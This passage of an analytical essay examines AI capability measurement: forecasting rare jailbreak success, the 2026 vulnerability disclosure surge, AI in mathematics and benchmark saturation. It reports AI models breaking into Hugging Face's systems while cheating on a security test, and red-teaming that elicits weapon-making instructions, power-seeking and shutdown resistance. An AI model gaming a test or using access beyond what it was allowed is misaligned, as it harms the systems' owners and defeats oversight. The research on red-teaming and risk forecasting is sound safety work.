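They estimate the constants C and k from the ten most effective prompts in the test, then extend the curve to larger n. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

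The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The first two rows are measurements from a test, and the rest are forecasts. In this example, −log Q falls by a third each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the best prompt works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

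Testing one answer from each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find nothing. But if a million people each wrote a prompt of the same kind, one of those prompts would probably work about once in every 15 attempts.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training write 100,000 prompts designed to elicit instructions for making it. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how effective the best prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating the answer many times.

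In extrapolations from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses averaged less than two percentage points in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, had an average error of about 250-fold and was too low 72% of the time.

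Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when a model answers each of up to 500,000 prompts once. Forecasts from samples of 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single prompt reliably produced one, because many tiny chances add up.

In a more realistic but smaller test, they generated complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. They also tried the method on unwanted actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They varied the standing instructions that give a model its role, such as health assistant or sales agent, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted choice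 were off by about five percentage points on average. But a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in real work.

A developer could use these forecasts to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion, but seldom one in a thousand from one in three thousand. Jones and colleagues tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 90,000 prompts to a billion adds another four orders of magnitude, and they expect the trend to continue that far but haven't shown it. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Real users change their approach when a model refuses and share the prompts that work, so the forecast accounts for more users of the same kind but not for new kinds of users.

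### The 2026 rise in disclosed software flaws

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it also launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud division, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The organizations therefore received a better model and much more funding to search for flaws at the same time.

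Disclosures of serious flaws at the 21 large organizations that Epoch AI follows were 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times that level in May. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) initially reported about 1,500 for June, slightly below the corrected figure. July's total was about five times the earlier record of 490.

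Epoch AI also publishes monthly counts for every organization that issues CVE records. The table adds together its "high" and "critical" categories.

| Month | Serious flaws published | Multiple of the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 1,634 | 1.0 |
| February 2026 | 1,905 | 1.2 |
| March | 2,926 | 1.8 |
| April | 2,561 | 1.6 |
| May | 3,247 | 2.0 |
| June | 4,125 | 2.5 |
| July | 5,421 | 3.3 |
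| November | 7,995 | 4.9 |

The March total, from before the announcement, was higher than the April total. Some organizations were already using Mythos Preview by then, which may explain part of that total. But Poleg, in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, counts the disclosures of twenty large technology companies separately and finds that the rise had begun by February. Poleg notes that these counts measure how much companies disclose, not how insecure their products are.

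Disclosures also rose faster at the 21 organizations than elsewhere. In July, all the others together published about 2,900 serious flaws, between 1.8 and 2.6 times their 2025 average. The range reflects uncertainty about the average for the 21, which can't have been above their record of 490. We'd expect disclosures to rise faster at the 21 if early access to Mythos Preview mattered, but also if the credits mattered, because several of the 21 received both.

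### A better model or more searching

The best evidence that a model is better comes from tests whose results don't depend on the number of users. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each benchmark gives every model the same tasks and a set number of attempts. Scores had risen roughly linearly since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

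Much of the gain came from newer and harder tests. In ExploitGym, for example, a model receives a description of a known flaw and has to exploit the flaw to run code of its own choosing on the target. The test covers 898 flaws in web browsers, Linux and other software. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often take control of a program in this way, which earlier models could rarely do. Claims that GPT-5.5 was just as good relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, or on results from an early version of Mythos Preview.

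A single incident can also be evidence of ability. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. According to Epoch AI, the models combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Their ability to do this did not depend on how many people were using OpenAI's products.

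The evidence on *finding* flaws is much weaker because models were already close to the top score on the available benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to rely mainly on the rise in disclosures and on reports from Anthropic's partners. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its security testing in less than three weeks. Amazon's cloud division said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and had found more ways to improve some of its best-tested code.

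These reports are good evidence that Mythos Preview is skilled at finding flaws, but the partners were also searching harder than before, so it is hard to tell from them how much the model improved on earlier ones. It found some flaws that had survived for years in heavily tested software, but an older model might have found them too if someone had spent as much money on running it. Mythos Preview found very little in the curl code library, which other AI tools had already checked.

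Anthropic had counted more than ten thousand flaws by 22 May. By a rough estimate, the credits came to less than $10,000 per flaw, even if the partners had already used all $100 million. If finding such flaws with an older model would also have cost $10,000 each, extra spending could account for the entire rise, but if it would have cost $50,000 each, the new model was at least five times as productive per dollar. Nobody has published the comparable figure for an older model. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, also added more searching from May onwards.

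Epoch AI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that it is unclear how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. This is a fair reading. Organizations found and published many more flaws, but disclosures would have risen in much the same way if the money had mattered more than the model.

Giving more people access to a model does not always increase every outcome. Anthropic opened this class of model to the general public with Claude Fable 5 in June. Epoch AI and Ipsos polled US adults that month and again in September, and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. A poll can miss small increases, and people may not know about attacks on companies that hold their data. But the number of flaws that software makers disclosed rose sharply over the same months.

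### More mathematicians using AI

Mathematicians' use of AI has grown even faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026, and 25% did in August. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

The sixfold rise in four months reflects several changes. Models improved over the summer, and some mathematicians who had given up on earlier ones may have tried again. Companies also made access easier. OpenAI's August post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a new programme offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. Authors who already used AI may also have become more willing to say so.

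It is also hard to tell from an acknowledgement what the model did, because a paper counts once whether its author used AI to tidy the English or to prove the main theorem. The 6% figure is closer to a measure of ability, but it would also grow if more mathematicians tried the same model on more problems. In biology, where 17% of preprints acknowledge language models, Epoch AI found that authors mention them almost as often as specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

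### Failures that nobody reports

Preprints and announcements leave out nearly all failed attempts. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay that grew out of his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) writes that most public evidence on AI in mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias: "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that people often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much compute they used or how much human help the model had.

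Tao explains in a post on the social network Mastodon that a person or company that applies an AI tool to an open problem and makes no progress has little incentive to report it. Failures that are reported also spread less widely on social media than successes.

Selective reporting can greatly distort a success rate. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed, a rate of 2%. If they publish every success but only one failure in a hundred, readers will see 20 successes and about ten failures, and the rate will look like 67%. If ten times as many people then make 10,000 attempts with the same model, the apparent rate will still be 67%, but readers will see 200 successes instead of 20.

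AI successes announced on the Erdős problems can be compared with a record of attempts, which is rarely possible elsewhere. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of these problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them with their current status. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro helped to solve one, it attracted wide attention. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a success rate of only 1–2% in a database of AI attempts compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven.

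Some of the successes were also less impressive than they seemed. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's view that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. A question may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to answer it. More than once, an AI "solved" a problem that already had a published solution. Many automated attempts will turn up many neglected questions, so the number of solved Erdős problems can rise quickly without the models getting better at hard ones.

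In August, OpenAI announced "a selection of ten results" on open problems. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* objected that the company gave a computing cost of about $2,000 but left out the problems it had failed to solve and the cost of those attempts.

OpenAI disclosed more in October, when *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* accompanied a much larger release, with estimates of the computing used and statistics on how many problems the company had attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the 722 papers formed 372 groups of results. Those 372 groups amount to a success rate of about 9%.

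That rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000. The model solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. Leech and colleagues also note that the overall rate is far below the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A harder list of problems could cause such a drop without any change in the model.

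The cost per result also changes once we include the failures. OpenAI says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. Leech and colleagues very roughly value that computing at $100 to $1,000. If each failed problem used as much computing as each successful one, the cost would be about 11 times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000 per result. It could be higher still if the model worked longer on the problems it couldn't solve.

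### Tests that separate the causes

In the table at the start of this section, an observer who sees only 100 successes in one year and 1,500 in the next can't tell how much a change in the success rate contributed to the increase. The observer doesn't know how many successes the old model would have had with the larger number of attempts, or the new model with the smaller number. The data on software flaws have the same gap, because they show only what organizations found with older models and ordinary effort in 2025 and with newer models and much more effort in 2026.

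In mathematics, researchers have begun to fill the gap. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 conjectures, which Bloom had chosen in advance from the open Erdős problems as the most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

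OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the five models, settled two of the conjectures. The other four, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. Two successes out of 68 would be weak evidence alone, but Adamczewski and Bloom later ran GPT-6 Astra again on the same problems. It settled one in all six attempts and the other in all four. The other models had failed all eight of their attempts at these two problems. If each attempt had had even a 50% chance of success, the chance of all eight failing would have been about 1 in 256. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra could settle problems that the earlier models couldn't on the same budget.

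The extra runs also show how much unreported failures matter. GPT-6 Astra eventually settled five of the 68 conjectures, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts (70%) on those five. A report that described only these problems would make the model look very reliable. But all 172 of its attempts at 56 other conjectures failed, and including them lowers the success rate to about 7%.

| | Conjectures settled | Total cost | Cost per settled conjecture |
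|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each, $300 limit | 2 | about $20,000 | about $10,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

With 11 times the spending, the model settled two and a half times as many conjectures. This is only a rough guide to the return on more spending, because the extra attempts varied in budget and set-up, and some repeated problems the model had already solved.

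Even a fixed budget takes some care to enforce. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test, so they used an earlier model's prices, but the real ones were about twice as high. They therefore excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. If they had counted it, the newest model would have scored higher partly because of higher spending.

In First Proof, a project that Tao recommends, mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online, and experts grade the answers. For seven of the ten problems in the second round, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Because every problem has a known solution, a failure is more informative than one on an open conjecture that may be out of anyone's reach. However, the total of seven combines the results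 of all four systems, and any single system may have solved fewer.

A similar test for software flaws would start with a fixed set of programs. Testers would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget to search them, then repeat the test with ten times the budget. They would log every attempt, including those that found nothing. Reviewers who didn't know which model had produced a report would decide whether each flaw was real and remove duplicates. The budget would have to include the reviewers' time, since fewer false alarms may be one of Mythos Preview's main advantages.

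Results per dollar could then differ from results per attempt. Jones and colleagues compared two models at writing prompts that draw out harmful answers. In one case, the more expensive model wrote more effective prompts, but the cheaper one did better for the same money because it could write ten times as many. Similarly, an older model might find more flaws than a newer one for the same money, even if each attempt were less likely to succeed.

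Such a test would need code whose flaws are still unknown. Once a software maker publishes a flaw, later models may train on the description and recall the flaw instead of finding it. Adamczewski and Bloom face the same problem with conjectures, and plan to drop any settled before a model's training data ended. Software testers could instead use new code each time, as long as both models search the same version before anyone publishes its flaws.

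## Apparent saturation: why measured results level off

A count can rise or level off whether or not the models are improving. *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026 reported that the upward trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index "continues unabated". The same issue linked to polls that found no detectable increase in cyber incidents among US adults.

A curve can flatten because models have reached a limit. It can also flatten because a test has no harder tasks left, searchers keep finding the same flaws, people can't check results as fast as models produce them, or defenders improve along with attackers. In these last four cases the saturation is only apparent. Each has other effects that can help identify it, such as a growing queue of unchecked results or a rising share of duplicate findings.

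### Tests with no room at the top

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked about equally good at hacking until people tried them on harder tests. One of these, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit for progress through 16 steps, the last of which is running code of the model's own choosing, so two models that both fall short can still get different scores.

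Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses to relate a model's capability to its score on a test:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but over a narrower range of capability.

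On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GPT-5.5 scores 162 and Mythos Preview 165. The table shows what the formula predicts for them on two invented tests with a slope of 0.2.

| Difficulty of the test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 1.4 points |
| 163 | 45.0% | 59.9% | 14.9 points |

The difference in capability is the same in both rows. On a 40-task test such as the widely used Cybench, a gap of 1.4 points is about half a task, and luck could easily produce or reverse it.

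Scores near zero cause a similar problem. Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in only two. The 90-fold jump is real, but two successes are too few to measure its size precisely. If the attempts were independent, Opus 4.6's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14% to 2.5%, which would put the ratio between about 30 and 500.

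### Combining tests into one scale

The index works around these limits by fitting every model's capability and every test's difficulty and slope at the same time, so no single test has to suit all the models. Suppose an old model has scores on an easy test and a medium one, and a new model has scores on the medium test and a hard one. The medium test connects them, so the fit can place both models and all three tests on one scale. Epoch AI sets the units of the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

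Scores near 0% or 100% contribute little to a model's position, because models of widely differing capability would get them. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The fit uses only test scores, without assumptions about how capability relates to release dates or computing power, so if the index keeps rising while individual tests level off, the rise does not come from a trend built into the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, argues that the same approach can detect a sudden acceleration.

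The index still depends on a supply of hard tests. Mythos Preview exploited every flaw that Anthropic tried it on in SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 programs that manage money on the Ethereum blockchain, so no later model can do better there. On CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs and Mythos 5 in 37%. If every available test were like SCONE-Bench, the index could no longer measure how far ahead the best model was. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more.

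A test's real maximum may also be well below 100%. ExploitGym's developers, for example, estimate that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow a model to run its own code, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. A model that exploited 60% of the flaws would already have reached 92% of that estimated maximum. For now, Epoch AI's results barely change if the maximum is set anywhere from 50% upwards.

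Errors in test questions can make scores level off too early. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 12 June, an audit of the mathematics test FrontierMath corrected small but critical errors in 42% of its problems. All models then scored higher, though their ranking stayed much the same. Someone who had seen only the earlier scores might have concluded that the faulty problems were too hard for the models.

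Experts can check whether a test has reached its ceiling by examining the tasks that every leading model fails and seeing whether a correct answer exists. If many of them are faulty, the levelling comes from the test. If they are sound, a harder test should still separate the models, unless the models have stopped improving.

### Finding the same flaws again

Software has no maximum score, but a search can still run short of new things to find. Suppose a program has N flaws that a model is able to find, all equally easy. Each find is equally likely to be any of them, whether or not someone has found it before. The chance that a particular flaw escapes one find is 1 − 1/N, and the chance that it escapes all of n finds is (1 − 1/N)^n. So

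expected distinct finds = N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^n] ≈ N × (1 − e^(−n/N))

| Flaws the model can find | Finds | Distinct flaws | Chance that the next find is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 865 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,460 | 51% |

The second thousand finds add only 233 distinct flaws, raising the count from 632 to 865. The count levels off towards 1,000 because that is the number of flaws this model can find. If a better model can find 3,000 flaws in the same software, 2,000 finds yield 1,460 distinct ones. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that the software is almost free of flaws or that AI has reached its limit.

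In practice nobody knows N. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way round this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, and it needs only a record of how often each flaw has turned up:

chance that the next find is new ≈ number of flaws found exactly once ÷ total number of finds

This works because a find whose flaw appears nowhere else in the record would have been new to someone who had seen all the other finds. The share of such finds therefore estimates the chance that the next find will be new. In the example with 1,000 flaws, about 368 turn up exactly once in the first 1,000 finds, so the estimate is 368 ÷ 1,000, or 37%, which matches the table. After 2,000 finds, about 271 flaws have turned up exactly once, and the estimate falls to 271 ÷ 2,000, or 14%.

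The method works only if the records include duplicate reports of the same flaw, so it doesn't work on a catalogue that lists each flaw once, as the CVE system aims to do.

Many flaws can remain even when the next find is unlikely to be new. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and 100 of them are easy to find and account for 90% of all finds, while the other 900 account for the remaining 10%. After 1,000 finds, including repeats, searchers will have found all the easy flaws and about 95 of the hard ones. The chance that the next find is new is then only 9%, but 80% of the flaws are still undiscovered. That 9% applies only to the same kind of search, and a different tool may find the hard flaws easily.

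### The cost of each new flaw

Software flaws vary enormously in how easy they are to find, so discoveries slow down long before every flaw has been found. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this in a large study of fuzzers, programs that feed partly random inputs to software and detect crashes. Running the same fuzzer on twice as many machines finds the known flaws in half the time, but finding more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. In their example, each additional flaw found within 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines.

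Suppose flaws are ranked from easiest to hardest to find, and each is half as likely as the one before to turn up in an hour of searching. Finding one more flaw then takes about twice as much searching. If one machine finds ten flaws a day, finding fifteen takes 32 machines, and finding twenty takes 1,024. An operator that multiplied its machines by 4.6, the yearly growth in the world's capacity to run agents, would find about two more flaws a day (log₂ 4.6 ≈ 2.2).

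This applies to searching longer with the same tool. A language model that reads the code may go straight to a flaw that a fuzzer would hit once in a billion inputs. Different flaws are easy for such a model, so the curve starts again. A forecaster can use Böhme and Falk's result to predict what extra chips will add to a search with today's model, but the result doesn't limit what the next model will find. Böhme and Falk studied only fuzzers, so their result also doesn't establish that language models follow the same law.

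The total number of remaining flaws is disputed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computation to ask whether flaws could be mathematically "dense", so that removing some always leaves others close by. It finds little support for the common assumption that the remaining number is manageably small. For measurement, the total matters less than how many flaws a given tool can find at a price someone will pay. That number changes with every new model and every new piece of code.

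### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies of human researchers give different estimates of how often a flaw is discovered independently more than once. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 flaws and their exploits, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws from public records of browsers and other software, and estimated that 15–20% have at least two independent discoverers within a year.

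If outsiders discovered a secret collection at a rate of 5.7% a year, about two-thirds of it would remain secret after seven years, compared with only about a quarter at 17.5%.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the samples. People who report flaws to browser makers often use similar tools and look for the kinds of flaws that earn rewards, so their finds overlap. The owner of a secret collection has reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find. Ablon and Bogart could also detect only rediscoveries that became public, so they would have missed an attacker who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Neither figure is the rediscovery rate for software in general.

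Both studies also predate AI agents that can search code on their own. If many people run the same few models, the flaws they find should overlap more, because copies of a model share the same skills and blind spots. More overlap would slow the growth in the number of distinct flaws found. It would also make repairs more useful, because attackers would be more likely to have found the flaws that defenders fix.

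A direct measurement would take two teams that search the same code without seeing each other's results. If one finds A flaws, the other finds B, and they have M in common, then

number of flaws within reach ≈ A × B ÷ M

If each team finds 300 flaws and 90 flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 1,000. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, as teams using the same model probably will. Repeating the search with two different models would show how much the estimate depends on the model.

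### The curl case

The best-known example of a search that found almost nothing is Mythos Preview's examination of curl, a library that many programs use to transfer data over the internet. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners on the code. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools.

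The new model may have been much better at finding flaws and still found very little, because the earlier tools may have already removed nearly every flaw a model could find. Epoch AI interprets the case as evidence that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws, which seems right for curl. The case is weaker evidence about ordinary software, because few programs have been checked as much.

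The false alarms fit a depleted pool too. Only one of Mythos Preview's five reports on curl was a real flaw, whereas outside reviewers have confirmed 94% of the findings they checked in Anthropic's wider search of open-source software. Suppose a model raises four false alarms in any program of curl's size. If the program has 60 flaws it can find, 94% of its reports will be correct. If the program has one, 20% will be. The model's skill is the same in both cases. (Five reports are too few to measure a rate, and reviewers may have seen the best of the wider set first.)

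Planting new flaws in a private copy of curl would help separate the explanations. If Mythos Preview found many planted flaws that the earlier tools missed, the real curl must have had few left for it to find. If it did no better than those tools, the maintainer's judgement would look right. Later searches of the version that Mythos Preview examined would also help, because any serious flaw found there would show that there had still been flaws to find.

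### The queue for checking and repair

People are the scarce resource for most open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in such software, from first suspicion to repair. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the findings and write reports on the real ones for the maintainers, who decide what to fix. The table compares the dashboard's figures for 2 November with earlier ones that Help Net Security reports.

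| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the models added about 91 candidates a day, outside firms reviewed 27, and maintainers patched three. The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, and the November figures include other Claude models, so the true increase in candidates may be smaller. By November, about 28,000 candidates had not been sent to an outside reviewer or directly to a maintainer. At the average pace since May, and with no new candidates, the firms would need almost three years to review them, and maintainers would need almost four to patch the flaws already reported.

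Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". While that holds, a model that found ten times as many flaws would hardly change the number confirmed or repaired. Anything that saved reviewers time, such as better evidence with each finding, would increase that number.

The shortage may be moving from reviewers to maintainers. The share of received reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Part of the fall may come from recent reports that nobody has had time to answer. About 3,200 of the November reports had also gone to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and those may include false alarms that the maintainers have to identify themselves.

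A growing review queue points to slow checking rather than a shortage of flaws to find. When flaws run out, searchers submit fewer new findings and more duplicates, and the queue shrinks. Here the queue grew, and the share of reviewed findings that proved real rose from 90.8% to 94.2%. This is good evidence that the supply of flaws wasn't running out. The evidence would be stronger if the dashboard separated duplicates, because its "confirmed" total includes flaws that someone else had already reported.

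The high confirmation rate may not hold for the whole queue. Anthropic gives priority to findings that seem serious, and the software security company Echo has pointed out that the findings reviewed by May were unlikely to be a random sample. Reviewing a few hundred findings drawn at random would settle this. Even if only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the queue would still contain more than 14,000 flaws.

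Review also changes how serious the flaws appear. By late May, 27 of the flaws had CVE records. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical and 15 high. After independent scoring and the maintainers' own assessments, one was critical and 16 were high, so the number rated critical or high fell from 23 to 17. In Temporal Server, for example, the model gave a critical rating to a flaw that attackers could use only if they already had privileged internal access, and the maintainers rated it low. A count of serious flaws can therefore fall because people have checked the flaws more carefully.

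Companies have a similar backlog. In July, Echo surveyed more than 80 senior security managers in the United States, and 37% said their biggest obstacle to a safer software supply chain was detecting more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to spend next on more detection. Echo sells products for this problem, but the results are consistent with Anthropic's figures.

The same bottleneck can arise in science, where someone has to test each idea. If a laboratory can run only 20 experiments a year, the number of hypotheses it confirms can stay level even as AI suggests far more to test.

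Leaving a hypothesis untested for a while does little harm, but attackers may find a flaw before anyone repairs it.

### When attack and defence grow together

The number of successful attacks can level off even if attackers keep improving, because the same AI models help defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. In both cases, growth in investment by both sides favours the attacker when both invest little and the defender when both invest a lot.

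The distinct-finds formula can be applied to a simplified version of the cyber case. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find. Attackers and defenders each make the same number of random finds, and defenders immediately repair every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws they have found and defenders have missed.

| Finds by each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use | Chance that they have at least one |
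|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0 | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 8.6 | over 99% |
| 70 | 51% | 25 | over 99% |
| 200 | 87% | 12 | over 99% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 48% |
| 700 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 8% |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. Once each side has found about 70, defenders repair usable flaws faster than attackers find new ones. But an attacker may need only one, and the chance of having one stays above 99% until defenders have found nearly every flaw. The number of usable flaws can therefore start falling long before anyone is noticeably safer.

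Immediate repair is the assumption furthest from the evidence. If each side finds a share u of the flaws, and defenders repair a share r of their finds in time, then

share of flaws attackers can use = u × (1 − r × u)

This peaks at u = 1/(2r), and since u can't exceed 1, there is a peak only if r is more than one half. If defenders repair in time less than half of what they find, more searching by both sides always helps attackers. On Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. That figure understates the final share because many of the reports were recent, and attackers may never look for most of these flaws. Still, for much open-source software, faster repair would do more than further searching to reach the point where more searching stops helping attackers.

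*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the related objection that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence, which many slower organizations may not do. A company that never installs updates doesn't benefit when its software supplier repairs a flaw. The average balance could therefore move towards defence while these organizations suffer more attacks.

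The balance depends on speed as well as investment. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who have to get through several defences before anyone detects them, and finds that the risk of a breach depends strongly on the relative speed of the two sides. Suppose that at each of ten defences, the attacker and the defender are equally likely to be first. One attack in 1,024 (2¹⁰) gets through all ten. If the defender is twice as likely as the attacker to be first, the figure is one in 59,049 (3¹⁰), so the defender can face about 58 times as many attacks at the same risk.

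AI could make either attackers or defenders faster. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts, so a faster model may not help them much.

### What the incident polls could miss

If attackers had gained a large advantage in 2026, more people should have experienced cyber incidents. Falkman Olsson and Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* found no detectable increase between the June and September Epoch AI and Ipsos polls, although software makers were disclosing far more flaws.

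The result counts against a very large and immediate rise in attacks on ordinary people. The smallest rise it can exclude depends on the number of respondents. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a survey on a different subject from the same partnership, had 2,015 respondents. If the two incident polls were about that size and 10% of adults reported an incident in June, the September figure would have had to exceed about 11.6% for the rise to be larger than the 90% margin of error. A rise just below that would affect about four million more people. If 1% of adults had experienced a rarer kind of incident, the number of victims could grow by half without the polls detecting it.

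The period was also short. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only at the end of August, so attackers had been able to run the model on their own machines for a few weeks at most by the September poll. They may need months to prepare an attack, and victims may learn of one months after it happens. If a hospital's systems fail, its patients may never hear that the cause was a cyberattack. The polls also covered only the United States, and they count people, so an attack that badly damages one company may not appear in them.

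The wording of a poll's questions can also create a ceiling. In AP-NORC's survey *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 92% of adults said they encountered a scam attempt at least once a month. Even if criminals sent ten times as many messages, that figure could rise by only eight percentage points. The figure for losses has much more room to rise, since only 17% said a scam had led them to give away money.

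The polls are consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that defenders keep up with attackers when investment is high. They are equally consistent with attackers having barely begun to use the new models, or with an increase too small to detect. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to count attempted and successful attacks separately. Attempts should rise and the share that succeeds should fall if defence is keeping up, but neither should change much if attackers have barely begun to use the models.

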